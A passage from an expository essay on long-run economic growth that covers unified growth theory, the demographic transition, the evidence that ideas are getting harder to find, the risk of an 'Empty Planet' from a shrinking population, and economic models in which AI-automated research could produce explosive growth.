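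The theory does not depend entirely on population growth. Galor and Weil point out that they could have assumed that the return to schooling depends on the level of technology instead of how fast it advances. Technology would then eventually become advanced enough to make schooling worthwhile even if the population never grew. They preferred their own version because the alternative amounts to assuming that new technology has always favoured skilled workers, and some inventions of the industrial revolution favoured unskilled ones.

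*Unified Growth Theory* (Galor 2024) builds on this model to explain inequality between countries as well as growth. In 1820 the richest region of the world had about three times the income per person of the poorest, and by 2001 it had about 18 times as much. In this wider theory, countries that went through the demographic transition earlier pulled ahead because their gains stopped going into a larger population sooner. *Fertility and Growth* (Galor 2012) shows that countries with earlier transitions had higher incomes in 2000. This correlation doesn't establish causation, since whatever made a country rich early could also have lowered its births early.

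### Did better technology make people richer before 1500?

Kremer assumed that better technology in the farming era increased population rather than living standards. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) tested this across countries for the years 1, 1000 and 1500. Ashraf and Galor could not simply compare technology with population density, because denser populations may have invented more.

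Ashraf and Galor therefore measured technology by how long ago each region had taken up farming. An early start gave a society a lead in other technologies, and regions that had farmed for longer had better communications and transport in the year 1000. To check that no hidden factor explained both early farming and high population density, they also used the number of domesticable wild plant and animal species in each region. These species helped determine when farming began but probably had no other effect on density thousands of years later.

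Among countries with income estimates for 1500, a 1% longer history of farming went with 1.34% higher population density but only 0.16% higher income per person, and the income effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Land that was 1% more productive went with 0.58% higher density and 0.04% higher income. In a larger group of 147 countries, a 1% longer history of farming went with 1.09% higher density. When Ashraf and Galor used the wild species as the source of variation, in the 96 countries with data on them, the estimate was 2.1%.

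The result for density is much firmer than the result for income. Income estimates exist for only 31 countries in 1500, 26 in 1000 and 29 in the year 1, too few for the check with wild species. The 1500 estimate is compatible with an income effect between about −0.1% and 0.4%. When Ashraf and Galor gave more weight to countries with larger populations, it rose to 0.28% but was still not statistically significant. Whoever estimated ancient incomes may also have had Malthus in mind. Angus Maddison, who compiled the figures, denied this, and Ashraf and Galor's checks for the problem did not change their conclusion.

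So better technology mostly increased the population, as the theory predicts for the first regime, though it may also have raised incomes slightly. The test covers only the period up to 1500, so it can't show why the regime ended.

### Why births fell

Economists have proposed several other causes of the fall in births. Galor's 2012 review compares them while arguing for his own theory, so his judgments of the others call for some caution.

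One explanation for the fall in births is that rising incomes make children more expensive, because parents lose more wages for each hour they spend with a child. Galor objects that births fell at about the same time in Western European countries with very different incomes. Those countries had similar growth rates, from 1.0% a year in the United Kingdom to 1.6% in Germany, which fits a theory in which parents respond to the speed of change. He also cites an international study covering 1870 to 2000, in which higher income was associated with more children after controlling for education and mortality.

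Galor puts the fertility declines in the same decade, but in his own 2004 survey the dates by which fertility had fallen 10% range from 1881 in Belgium to 1922 in Ireland. Similar growth rates cannot explain this forty-year gap.

Another explanation is that parents needed fewer births once more children survived. But deaths in England began to fall in the 1730s, about 140 years before births did, and births rose until 1800. Also, if parents want three surviving children, lower mortality lets them have fewer births but doesn't change the number of survivors. It would slow population growth only if parents had been having extra children as insurance against deaths. The economist Matthias Doepke calculated that the fall in child deaths in England between 1861 and 1951 should by itself have slightly increased the number of surviving children.

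Rising women's wages are a more serious rival explanation for the fall in births. If mothers do most of the child-rearing, a rise in women's pay relative to men's raises the cost of a child by more than it raises the family's income, so couples have fewer children. Galor and Weil proposed this mechanism themselves in 1996. In England, women's literacy rose from 76% of men's in 1840 to equality by 1900, and research on Sweden and France links smaller gaps between men and women to fewer births. Galor treats the mechanism as a complement to the theory, since growing demand for mental rather than physical work raises both the return to schooling and women's wages.

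Galor also considers the idea that parents stopped needing children to support them in old age once they could save through banks and markets. He thinks this played a minor part, since richer people, who presumably had better access to credit, had more surviving children than the poor before the transition.

Evidence from Prussia and England supports a trade-off between the number of children in a family and their schooling. Prussian regions with more education had a larger fall in births in the nineteenth century. In 26 English parishes between 1580 and 1871, Klemp and Weisdorf found that each additional sibling made all the children in a family less likely to be literate. They used differences in how easily couples conceived, so that the result would not just reflect educated parents wanting small families.

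The cleanest test of whether a higher return to schooling reduces births comes from the American South, where a campaign around 1910 eradicated hookworm, an intestinal parasite. Infected children learned less at school, so eradication raised the return to schooling. The disease rarely killed and few adults had it, so eradication had little other effect on family size. Bleakley and Lange found that births fell where the return to schooling rose.

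These studies show that parents make the trade, but not that faster technological change led them to make it. *Testing unified growth theory* (2023) tests that step with data from 21 rich countries between 1750 and 2000. It measures technological progress by patents per person, research spending and investment in machinery. Faster progress raised schooling and lowered births, even after allowing for income growth, mortality and the gap between men's and women's wages. The paper also uses foreign patenting, weighted by how closely related the populations were, to isolate changes in technology that did not come from a country's own schools. This is probably the best support for the mechanism, but it depends on patents being a good measure of technology as far back as the eighteenth century.

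### Schooling came late

In the model, technology and schooling speed each other up from the moment stagnation ends, but in Britain they didn't start together. Galor's 2004 survey divides the industrial revolution into two phases, and in the first, from about 1760 to 1830, schooling mattered little. Literacy barely changed, the state spent almost nothing on teaching ordinary people to read, and workers learned their skills on the job. Capital investment, meanwhile, nearly doubled, from 6% to 11.7% of output.

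Demand for skills rose in the second phase. The average schooling of male workers hardly changed until the 1830s and then tripled by the start of the twentieth century. The share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40% in 1870 to 100% in 1900, while the number of children per woman fell from about 5 in 1875 to 2.4 in 1920. The theory therefore fits the timing of the fall in births well. But if schooling was not rising in the first phase, the acceleration of British growth must have had another cause, at least for several decades.

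France poses the opposite problem, because births there began to fall in the second half of the eighteenth century, before industry could have created much demand for skilled workers. Galor calls the timing an anomaly. A second decline, from 27 births per 1,000 people in 1865 to 20 in 1910, does fit the theory. Falling mortality doesn't explain the first decline either, because France is one of the few countries where deaths did not fall first. French parents evidently had some other reason to limit their families, and parents elsewhere may have had it too.

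### When English productivity began to grow

The timing problem gets worse if growth started earlier than the industrial revolution. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used wages and population to estimate English productivity from 1250 to 1870. When methods don't change, more workers on the same land mean lower wages. Plague halved the English population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose sharply. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both had returned almost exactly to their 1300 levels.

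England's wages in 1630 were no higher than they had been earlier at the same population, so productivity growth was about zero until 1600. Wages and population then began to rise together. Estimated productivity growth was 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. Even the later rate, about 0.5% a year, is low by modern standards.

If productivity growth began in 1600, mass schooling cannot have started it, because English schooling began its main rise more than two centuries later. A larger English population cannot have started it either, since England had no more people in 1630 than in 1300. Ideas cross borders, though, so England's population is a poor test of the loop. The margin of error also allows for the very slow growth before 1600 that Kremer's figures imply. But the change in 1600 looks more like a break than a step in a gradual acceleration.

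The estimates support the middle regime in one respect, which is that higher incomes were still increasing the population while productivity grew. The English population rose from 6 million to almost 20 million between 1740 and 1860, and Bouscasse and colleagues could explain most of this increase by rising incomes once they counted the extra days people were working. The growing population was also pushing wages down, which would explain why English wages stagnated in the early industrial revolution.

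But they found only a weak link from income to population. A doubling of income raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade. After a plague, the population took more than a century to recover half of its loss, whereas Kremer's simple model assumes that population adjusts at once. Because population responded so slowly, even modest productivity growth could keep incomes well above their old level for several hundred years, as may have happened in ancient Rome or Song China.

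Galor asks in his 2004 survey whether sustained growth could have happened without the demographic transition. In his theory, the transition is central to freeing incomes from population growth. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of that change to land's declining importance in production. Before the industrial revolution, 1% more land would have raised English output by about 0.54%, compared with 0.29% by 1860. Energy from coal did not have to be grown on land, so extra people lowered wages much less. At the productivity growth of the mid-nineteenth century, wages would eventually have risen 19-fold even if income had kept its old effect on births. This would have taken centuries, so the fall in births probably still made people richer much sooner.

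The English estimate of land's share also makes an explosive population loop less plausible. If the share s was 0.54 everywhere in the farming era, instead of the 1/3 that Kremer called generous, the loop would accelerate only if β was below about 1.9, and the modern estimate of β is 3.1. The 0.54 is inferred from how much wages moved after the Black Death, not from what landlords earned, and it may not hold for the rest of the world.

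### Rewards for invention

If population and schooling did not start modern growth, something else must have raised the number of people looking for ideas. Charles Jones's 2001 paper *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* includes the population loop in its model. In its simulations, though, the transition to modern growth comes mostly from a rise in the share of output paid to inventors for their ideas, through property rights and similar institutions.

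In the ideas production function, research effort L is the population multiplied by the share of people who do research. World population only about doubled between 1500 and 1800, so with λ = 1, population growth alone could at most have doubled the flow of ideas. If better rewards raise the share of people doing research from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the flow rises tenfold with the same population.

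In Galor and Weil's model, the take-off is bound to happen eventually, because population growth by itself brings the economy to the threshold. If rewards for invention were decisive instead, the take-off depended on institutions, and a society with poor ones could have stayed in the first regime for far longer with the same number of people. We would then still need to explain why institutions improved when they did.

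England's dates fit neither account perfectly. Historians often credit the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which strengthened Parliament against the king, with making property more secure. But productivity growth began around 1600, so the revolution cannot have started it, though it may have helped later. Bouscasse and colleagues suggest looking at earlier changes, including the Reformation, the decline of feudalism, printing and the spread of literacy, and overseas trade. Some of these could have raised the rewards for new ideas without any new law, so the early start counts against the version of the institutional account that credits 1688, but not against all versions.

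Joel Mokyr, an economic historian who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, has stressed another cause, which Galor (2026) describes in *Engines of Growth and Inequality in the Wealth of Nations* as a tightening link between theoretical knowledge and its practical use. In the ideas production function, this would make the same research effort more productive without a larger population or a larger share of people doing research.

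The evidence allows for several of these causes at once, and the most likely account seems to be a mixed one, in which a larger population made more ideas possible, institutions or culture determined when and where people began to produce them, and schooling arrived in time to sustain growth and lower births. Galor and Weil also expect culture and public education to affect how soon a country takes off, and they suggest that grain from the New World and emigration to it may have helped Europe by easing its shortage of land.

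### After the modern growth regime

Galor and Weil predict only that population growth in the modern regime will be slower than at its peak. The rate matters because, in their model, the speed of technological change depends on the size of the population. If the population is constant, so are schooling and technology growth, and the modern regime can last forever. If the population keeps growing, technology growth keeps speeding up. If it shrinks, technology growth and schooling both fall.

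The dependence on population size comes from assuming that ideas do not get harder to find (β = 0 in the ideas production function). Galor and Weil also describe a version closer to semi-endogenous growth, in which the growth of technology depends on the growth of population, and the economy settles into steady growth that corrects itself. If population growth fell, technology would improve more slowly, schooling would be worth less, and parents would have more children again. No such correction is visible so far. Geruso and Spears found no rebound in countries where lifetime births had fallen low. The correction might need a larger slowdown in technology than has yet happened, or parents might now have small families for reasons the model leaves out.

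Unified models differ on how economies reach steady growth. In the standard ones, including Galor and Weil's, growth speeds up during the transition and approaches its long-run rate from below. *The empirics of economic growth over time and across nations* (Cervellati, Meyerheim and Sunde, 2022) adds machines and buildings to the model and assumes that skilled workers make better use of them. People then build up skills and capital at the same time, and growth temporarily rises above its long-run rate before slowing down. Cervellati and colleagues think this explains part of the slowdown in rich countries in recent decades. If they are right, some twentieth-century growth was a one-time gain from finishing the transition, and returning to that pace would need a new source of growth.

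None of these models has a fourth regime. Galor and Weil showed that slow changes within a regime can end it without an outside shock, but this doesn't mean that the modern regime will end in the same way. In their model, the move to a new regime required a population that kept growing and a threshold above which parents chose schooling. A move to a fourth regime would require new conditions.

Galor and Weil assume that new technologies mostly raise the demand for skilled people, at least at first, and they accept that the effect would be weaker if technology reduced the need for skill in the long run. In their model, technology that made schooling less valuable would instead lead parents to have more children. It is doubtful that real parents would do this, since the evidence suggests many other reasons for small families.

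Galor and Weil also left physical capital out of their model, because it had no part in the mechanism they wanted to explain. Technology in the model improves only through population size and schooling, so higher output can increase research only through the children that parents raise.

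## What the demographic transition ended and what it left working

The demographic transition stopped only one part of the feedback between population and ideas: rising income no longer made populations grow faster. That was enough to end the loop, but people still produced ideas, schooling made them better at it, and income per person kept rising for more than a century. How long it can keep rising depends on how far the remaining parts can make up for the lost one.

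### One link of three reversed

Higher income used to speed up population growth, but today women in richer countries generally have fewer children. The world average is 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990, according to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*, which summarizes 2024 United Nations estimates.

The relationship between income and fertility may be changing again. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the recent fall in births has been strongest in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women, according to their abstract reprinted on Marginal Revolution. The Chinese outlet Red Star News (2026) reports that they think the richest countries may end up with the world's highest fertility, though still below replacement. Higher income would then go with more births again, but the population loop would not restart, because every country's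 population would shrink, with rich countries shrinking more slowly.

A larger population still produces more ideas, because a thousand researchers find more than a hundred would and everyone can use what they find. But higher output no longer increases the number of people who could become researchers.

The link from schooling to ideas became stronger. As Galor and Weil's model predicts, parents had fewer children and educated each for longer. With more education, a far larger share of people could work in research, and for much of the twentieth century research effort grew mostly this way.

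### Richer people, slower total growth

Galor argues that the fall in births allowed income per person to rise because population growth no longer absorbed most of the gains from technology. Economists who start from total output, such as Kremer and Roodman, see the same event as the end of accelerating growth, which is compatible with Galor's account.

In a farming economy where land's share of income is 1/3 and technology improves by 0.5% a year, population grows by 1.5% a year if it adjusts fully to income. Output also grows by 1.5%, so income per person doesn't rise. If births then fall until the population is constant and nothing else changes, the same technological progress raises output by only 0.5% a year, but income per person now grows at that rate too.

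The example also shows why the acceleration ended. With a constant population, the number of potential inventors no longer rises by 1.5% a year, and the 0.5% itself begins to shrink as ideas get harder to find. So the fall in births made people richer and removed the source of faster growth later on. (Land's share fell as well, which made people richer still, but the example holds it fixed to isolate the effect of births.)

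### The semi-endogenous result

After the transition, growth in ideas depended on how fast research effort could grow by other means. Technology grows at a constant rate g only when growth in research effort, n, exactly offsets the rising difficulty of finding ideas, which happens when

g = λn / β

This is the main result of semi-endogenous growth theory, which Jones set out in 1995. With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, 1% annual growth in the number of researchers produces about 0.32% annual growth in technology. For technology to grow at 2% a year, research effort would have to grow by 6.2% a year, doubling every eleven years. If research effort stayed constant, technology growth that started at 1% a year would fall to about 0.4% after fifty years and 0.24% after a hundred.

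A one-time increase in research spending, even if sustained, would raise the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. If a government doubled the share of people doing research and kept it there, technology would grow faster for a while and end up about 25% higher than it would otherwise have been.

The ratio λ/β matters more here than either number alone, and a second estimate of it is similar. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) divides the growth rate of US technology, 1.61% a year, by that of research effort, 4.2% a year, to get 0.38. This method assumes that technology grew at a constant rate, while the lower estimate of 0.32 accounts for a slowdown in growth. That difference in method probably explains much of the gap.

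### Falling research productivity

The β of 3.1 comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020). They defined research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the effective number of researchers. To calculate that number, they divided research spending by the wage of highly skilled workers, so it includes spending on laboratories and computers as well as salaries.

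For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has roughly halved, so research productivity has fallen about 41-fold, or 5.1% a year. With λ = 1, each 1% rise in technology lowers research productivity by β%. Technology grew a little over 1.6% a year, so β is 5.1% divided by that rate, or 3.1.

Another possible explanation for the national figures is that researchers are spread over more kinds of product as the economy grows. Each line of research could then be as productive as ever, and a constant population could sustain growth forever. Bloom and colleagues tested this by looking at single products and industries, where the number of research lines is not growing in the same way.

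Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Keeping up this pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In farming, yields of maize, soybeans, cotton and wheat rose at a fairly steady rate while research effort multiplied. In medicine, research effort rose about ninefold between 1970 and 2014, and the number of newly approved drugs per unit of effort fell about fivefold. Measured by years of life saved, cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s and less productive afterwards. Research productivity also fell in most of the individual firms they studied.

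This is strong evidence that researchers are not merely spread more thinly. It shows that β is positive in many places, though it can be much lower in some industries than in the economy as a whole.

### Are ideas harder to find, or harder to measure?

In a short comment on the paper, Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark. If each researcher adds the same absolute amount to technology every year, the percentage gain falls as technology advances, but it seems odd to say that ideas have become harder to find. This would be a good objection if β were 1, but with a β of 3.1 the absolute gain per researcher also falls, by about three-quarters each time technology doubles. The objection does apply to chips, because density has risen so fast that β is only about 0.2, so each researcher now adds many more transistors than in the 1970s.

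Another objection is that productivity growth is a poor measure of ideas. Many researchers do not adopt Bloom and colleagues' framing, according to an OECD chapter on the subject. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) counted US firms' patents rather than relying on productivity growth, and found that patents per unit of research input were rising. When a firm's patenting grew, its output per worker also tended to grow, and this relationship was fairly steady over four decades. But firms grew more slowly for reasons unrelated to their patents.

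A rise in patents alone would be weak evidence, because firms can file more of them for legal or strategic reasons without inventing more. The steady connection between patents and firm growth is more persuasive, because worthless patents should have weakened it. If Fort and colleagues are right, the fall in research productivity reflects both the difficulty of finding ideas and some other drag on growth. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an article in Asterisk, suggests that the other drag may be that ideas have become harder to sell. Whatever the other drag is, the true β would be below 3.1, and growth in research would add more to economic growth than the 0.32 ratio implies.

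Research effort is also hard to measure. Formal research departments were rarer in the 1930s, and tinkering in workshops did not appear in research budgets. If statisticians missed more research then than now, they have overstated its growth, and the estimate of β is again too high. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, lists other difficulties, including scarce data, models that fit the wrong process, and inputs and outputs that move so closely together that it is hard to separate cause from effect. These problems can make the estimates very uncertain.

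The estimate of 3.1 for β is rough and probably high. If β were 1.5, 1% growth in researchers would produce 0.67% growth in technology, about twice as much as with 3.1. But the main conclusion would still hold, because for any β above zero, growth fades if the number of researchers stays constant.

### How growth stayed near 2%

World population growth has slowed since 1968, and population growth in rich countries had slowed long before. The semi-endogenous formula predicts that growth in income per person should have slowed too, but in the United States that growth stayed close to 2% a year for most of that time.

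Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, attributes this to several temporary sources of growth that filled the gap. People spent more years in school. Research investment rose as a share of the economy in the United States and other countries, and Americans benefited from foreign ideas. Jones also counts a fall in misallocation, meaning that fewer people and machines were poorly used. When law and medicine opened to women, for example, many talented people moved into jobs where they produced more.

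None of these can continue forever. If research effort grows by 4.2% a year while the population grows by 1.2%, the share of people in research must grow by about 3% a year. A share that starts at 1% of workers would reach 100% in roughly 155 years. A real economy also needs people to grow food and do other work, so the share would stop rising far sooner. Schooling has a ceiling too, and a country can remove a barrier to talent only once.

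Jones estimates that population growth accounts for only about 20% of US growth since 1950, and that temporary sources (improvements in schooling, research shares and the allocation of talent) account for more than 80%. If total growth was 2% a year, population growth contributed about 0.4 percentage points. Growth would fall to roughly that rate if the temporary sources ended and the population kept growing at its past rate, and it would fall further if population growth slowed.

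Jones splits growth up using the semi-endogenous formula, so the estimate is only as reliable as the formula and its β. The steadiness of growth is awkward for the theory. If schooling, research and better use of talent each rose for its own reasons, it is a surprising coincidence that together they produced nearly the same 2% growth for so long. The formula partly explains this, because bursts of fast growth make further ideas harder to find, but with a β of about 3 this correction takes decades.

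The rival theory, in which ideas do not get harder to find (β = 0), easily explains steady growth. But if it were true, a large rise in the number of researchers should have caused a large rise in the growth rate. Research effort rose more than twentyfold, and growth did not rise at all. The semi-endogenous account is therefore the better of the two, even though it relies on a coincidence.

The temporary sources of growth may also last a long time. Jones calls one of them "finding new Einsteins", meaning reaching talented people who never had the chance to do research. Until recently, China and India educated only a fraction of their potential scientists, and barriers have kept many women from becoming inventors. Reaching these people would still be a level effect, but there are so many of them that it might support growth for several decades.

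### What a shrinking population would do

The world's population is now likely to start shrinking this century. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), still the latest full edition in September 2026, projects that the population will rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. The projection for 2100 is 700 million lower than the one made a decade earlier. The estimated chance of a peak before 2100 is 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. More than half of all countries already have fewer than 2.1 births per woman, and a quarter of the world's people live in countries whose population has already peaked.

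Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick also project a lower peak, of about 9 billion people in 2056. Red Star News reports their estimate of world fertility in 2026 as about 2.2 births per woman or lower. That can be below replacement even though it is above 2.1, because more girls in poorer countries die before they can have children, which slightly raises the world's replacement rate. In their projection, population keeps growing for thirty years after 2026 because the large generations born earlier are still having children.

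They argue that no common explanation of falling births fits the pattern, and conjecture that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. Small changes in behaviour can then lower the average a lot, because people have children in whole numbers. If half of all women have one child fewer, the average falls from 1.8 to 1.3. They see nothing in an economy that would push the average back to 2.1.

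In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones shows that if a shrinking population makes research effort fall at a constant rate forever, each year adds fewer ideas than the last and the total approaches a ceiling. Income per person stops rising while the population slowly disappears, an outcome Jones calls the "Empty Planet".

The table compares this with a constant or growing population. With β = 3 and λ = 1, technology starts at 1 and at first grows by 1% a year. Income per person grows at the same rate as technology.

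| Years from now | Researchers grow 1% a year | Researchers stay constant | Researchers fall 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.43 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 1.83 | 1.59 | 1.43 |
| 200 | 2.72 | 1.91 | 1.53 |
| 500 | 7.62 | 2.52 | 1.58 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.59 |

The ceiling is 1.59 because a research force that shrinks by 1% a year forever does, in total, only as much work as today's force would do in 100 years if it stayed the same size. If it shrank by 0.5% a year, it would do 200 years' worth of work, and the ceiling would be 1.91.

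With λ = 3/4 and β = 2, which fit the same evidence, the ceiling on income is about 90% above today's level instead of about 60%. If ideas did not get harder to find, a constant population would have exponential growth forever, but a population falling by 1% a year would still end up only about 2.7 times as rich as today.

After fifty years, an economy with a shrinking research force would be only about 9% poorer than one with a growing force. The effect of falling births is therefore unlikely to show up in income figures soon, and a slowdown over a few decades could easily have other causes.

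Jones also considers what governments could do if parents have fewer children than would be best for society. If a government encourages births early enough, population and income can both keep growing. If it waits too long, even the best policy from then on leads to the Empty Planet.

The prediction could fail in several ways. Fewer people would share the existing machines and buildings, which would make each worker more productive. But capital wears out at 3% to 5% a year or more, and population is unlikely to fall by much more than 1% a year, so the stock of capital would shrink along with the workforce and the gain would not keep growing. Firms short of workers may also automate. According to an MIT page that draws on *Baby Busts and Growth Booms* (2026), by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and co-authors, China leads the world in developing and adopting robots, but whether this will make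 up for its falling population is an open question. Today's robots raise output per worker but don't add to the number of people looking for ideas.

A more serious doubt is whether births will stay low for centuries. Groups that keep having large families become a larger share of the population, and their children may do the same. Jones mentions Israel's ultra-Orthodox community, whose fertility has been above seven in recent decades, but doesn't pursue the point. On the timescale of the table, though, it could matter a lot. A group that doubles every generation grows about a thousandfold in ten generations, or roughly 250 to 300 years. Nobody can know whether its descendants would keep having such large families, or how many of them would go into research. Jones's result describes what happens if births stay low, and the evidence that they will is much better for the next few decades than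 for the next few centuries.

### Was the acceleration cancelled around 1960?

In a popular version of this history, the world economy was heading for infinite growth in the early twenty-first century until falling births ended that trend around 1960. The time world output took to double had been shrinking for thousands of years, but this stopped after about 1960. World population stopped growing hyperbolically at about the same time. The argument is that technology depends on people, so its acceleration had to end when population's did.

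Dating the end of accelerating growth to 1960 fits total world output much better than it fits the countries where most new technology came from. Jones's *The Facts of Economic Growth* shows that US income per person has grown steadily at about 2.0% a year since the late nineteenth century. In a 1995 paper, Jones imagined an economist in 1929 who extended the trend of the previous fifty years to 1987. The forecast would have missed actual income by only about 5%, or less than 0.1 percentage points of growth a year, over almost six decades that included the Great Depression and a world war. In this record, growth was not accelerating before 1960.

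World output could still accelerate after 1870 because it depends on more than new ideas. Falling death rates in poorer countries caused a surge in population, and countries such as Japan adopted technology invented elsewhere. Both could raise world growth only temporarily, because death rates can fall only so far and a country can close the gap with the leaders only once. When these effects faded, world growth stopped rising, even though invention in the leading countries had not slowed.

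Total output in the United States shows the transition more clearly than income per person does. The American population grew by about 2.3% a year in the 1880s and 0.7% a year in the 2010s. If income per person grew at 2% a year throughout, total growth would have fallen from over 4% to under 3%. By this measure, growth slowed over more than a century, with no sharp break in 1960.

Productivity growth in advanced economies also began to slow too early for lower births around 1960 to have caused it. The slowdown began about fifty years ago. World population growth peaked in 1968, and the children whom parents did not have in the 1960s could not have become researchers until the late 1980s at the earliest.

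The graph that usually accompanies the claim exaggerates the break. It plots the doubling time of world output against the number of years before 2020, with both on logarithmic scales. The years 1960 and 2010 are 60 and 10 years before 2020, and this sixfold difference stretches the last few decades over a large part of the graph. If we count back from 2100, they are at 140 and 90 years, so the recent points bunch together and a single straight line passes close to them. We therefore can't date the break from the graph alone, but we can from population figures, because world population growth has clearly fallen since the late 1960s.

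The forum post *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* is more hopeful about the long record. It argues that ideas have always been getting harder to find, but people have usually become better at finding them even faster, so deceleration is the exception in history. This is a fair description of the past, but in the farming era it was true partly because better technology increased the population, and that link has reversed. Since then, research effort has kept growing because a rising share of people have gone into research. If Jones's accounting is right, most of the transition's effect on the growth of ideas will come when that share stops rising, which has no connection with 1960.

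## How automated research could replace population growth

The argument that AI could restart the feedback between output and ideas has four premises. Technology advances only if someone or something does research. The number of human researchers no longer grows when output rises. The number of machines does, because a richer economy can build more of them. And machines could do research. If all four premises are true, higher output leads to more research, which raises output again. This research-automation loop would then play the role that the population loop played in the farming era.

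Economists disagree mainly about how much research machines could do and whether the feedback between ideas and growth would be strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

### The first model of automated research

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones, was the first formal version of the argument in growth theory. They treat AI as the latest stage of the automation that began with the spinning jenny and the steam engine. In their model, research consists of many tasks, and capital (machines, buildings and computers) gradually takes over more of them.

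If capital does every research task, it replaces L in the ideas production function. Capital grows with output and output grows with technology, so doubling technology eventually doubles research effort. Doubling technology also makes ideas harder to find, by a factor of 2^β. With λ = 1, growth therefore speeds up if β is below 1, whereas with a fixed number of human researchers it speeds up only if β is below 0.

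Aghion and colleagues also found that machines need not do everything. They considered a case in which machines and people can replace each other fairly easily. In simplified form, growth is then explosive if

f / ((1 − α) · β) > 1

Here f is the share of research tasks that machines do, α is capital's share of income and 1 − α is labour's share. Labour's share appears because better technology raises output, and some of the extra output becomes new capital, which raises output again. With a labour share of 0.6, a 1% improvement in technology eventually raises output by about 1.67%. If f, labour's share and β are all 0.5, the expression equals 2 and growth explodes, but these values are only illustrative. With a β of 3.1 and a labour share of 0.6, the expression reaches only 0.54 even if machines do all the research.

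The same chapter describes a milder possibility, in which automation replaces population growth without any acceleration in growth. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human research tasks each year, the same number of researchers concentrates on fewer tasks, so research effort grows as if the number of researchers were rising. At 5% a year, the number of researchers per remaining task grows by about 5.3% a year. With a β of 3.1, technology can then grow by at least 1.7% a year with a constant population, provided there are plenty of machines.

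### The explosion condition

Davidson and colleagues extended the argument from one kind of research to several. In their model, the amount of AI labour depends on how many chips there are, how good the chips are and how efficiently the software uses them. Money buys more chips, chip research makes them better, and software research gets more work out of each one. Growth is explosive if

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1

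Each f is the share of human work that AI has taken over in one part of the economy. Y is the production of goods and services, S is software research, H is hardware (chip) research, and A is all other research, which improves technology in general. Each β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find in one kind of research, with λ = 1.

The formula comes from tracing the effects of a 1% rise in AI labour. If AI does a share fS of software research, effort there rises by fS%. This improves software by fS/βS% before the growing difficulty of finding ideas offsets the extra effort. Chip research works in the same way and adds fH/βH%. General research improves technology by fA/βA%, and the extra capital multiplies the effect on output by 1/(1 − α), as in the earlier model. AI's work in production raises output by fY% once capital has caught up.

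Higher output pays for proportionally more chips, so the sum of the four effects is the percentage by which AI labour rises as a result of the first 1% increase. Each round of the loop is larger than the last if this sum is above 1, and smaller if it is below 1. In the second case, automation boosts growth temporarily and raises the long-run rate only if something else, such as population, keeps growing.

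The table uses βS = 1, βH = 0.2, βA = 3.1 and a labour share of 0.6.

| What AI automates | Contribution if AI does all of it | Share that reaches the threshold alone |
|---|---|---|
| Production of goods and services | 1 | 100% |
| Software research | 1 | 100% |
| Chip research | 5 | 20% |
| All other research | 0.54 | not possible |

The contributions add up to about 7.5, so growth becomes explosive once AI does about 13% of the work in every part of the economy. If AI works only in software and chip research, the threshold is about 17%. If AI did all software research and nothing else, the total would be exactly 1, so any AI work in another part of the economy would make growth explosive.

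These thresholds are low mainly because of chips, which account for two-thirds of the total. The βH of 0.2 comes from the history of Moore's law, in which chip performance grew about five times as fast as the workforce improving it. Trammell and Korinek point out that this estimate assumes the chip industry gained nothing from research in other industries. If it did, chip researchers were less productive than they look, and βH is higher. If βH were 0.4, AI would have to do 40% of chip research to reach the threshold in that industry alone, or about 20% of the work everywhere.

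In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues let AI do all software research and 5% of the work in the other sectors. This produced a singularity, meaning growth to infinity at a finite date, within six years. With the values in the table, software contributes 1 and the other sectors about 0.33, of which chip research provides 0.25. The total of about 1.33 is above the threshold, even though AI does only 5% of the work outside software.

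The six-year figure depends on how much research AI has already taken over. The simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, so it is not evidence that this will happen soon. The useful result is that a small amount of automation elsewhere can make a software feedback loop accelerate if it is already close to doing so.

### The old loop and the new one

Kremer's population loop accelerated only if land's share of income, s, times β was below 1, so 1/(sβ) measures the loop's strength. The same measure works for automated research because both loops contain an input that does not grow with output, which was land in the farming era and is human labour today. The table uses a β of 3.1 throughout.

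| Loop | Fixed input | Share of income (s) | Strength, 1/(sβ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population, with Kremer's higher land share | land | 1/3 | 0.97 |
| Population, with the English estimate | land | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Population, with Kremer's lower land share | land | 0.10 | 3.2 |
| Automated general research only | human labour | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Automated general research and production | natural resources | 0.05 | 6.5 |

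With a land share of 1/3, the population loop was almost exactly at the threshold, and automated general research would be only a little over half as strong. The difference comes entirely from the fixed input, which was land in the farming economy and is human labor today. A 1% improvement in technology eventually supported 3% more people then, but it would pay for only about 1.67% more machines now. Extra people also did farm work, while machines that only do research leave production to a fixed number of human workers, which limits the output that pays for the machines.

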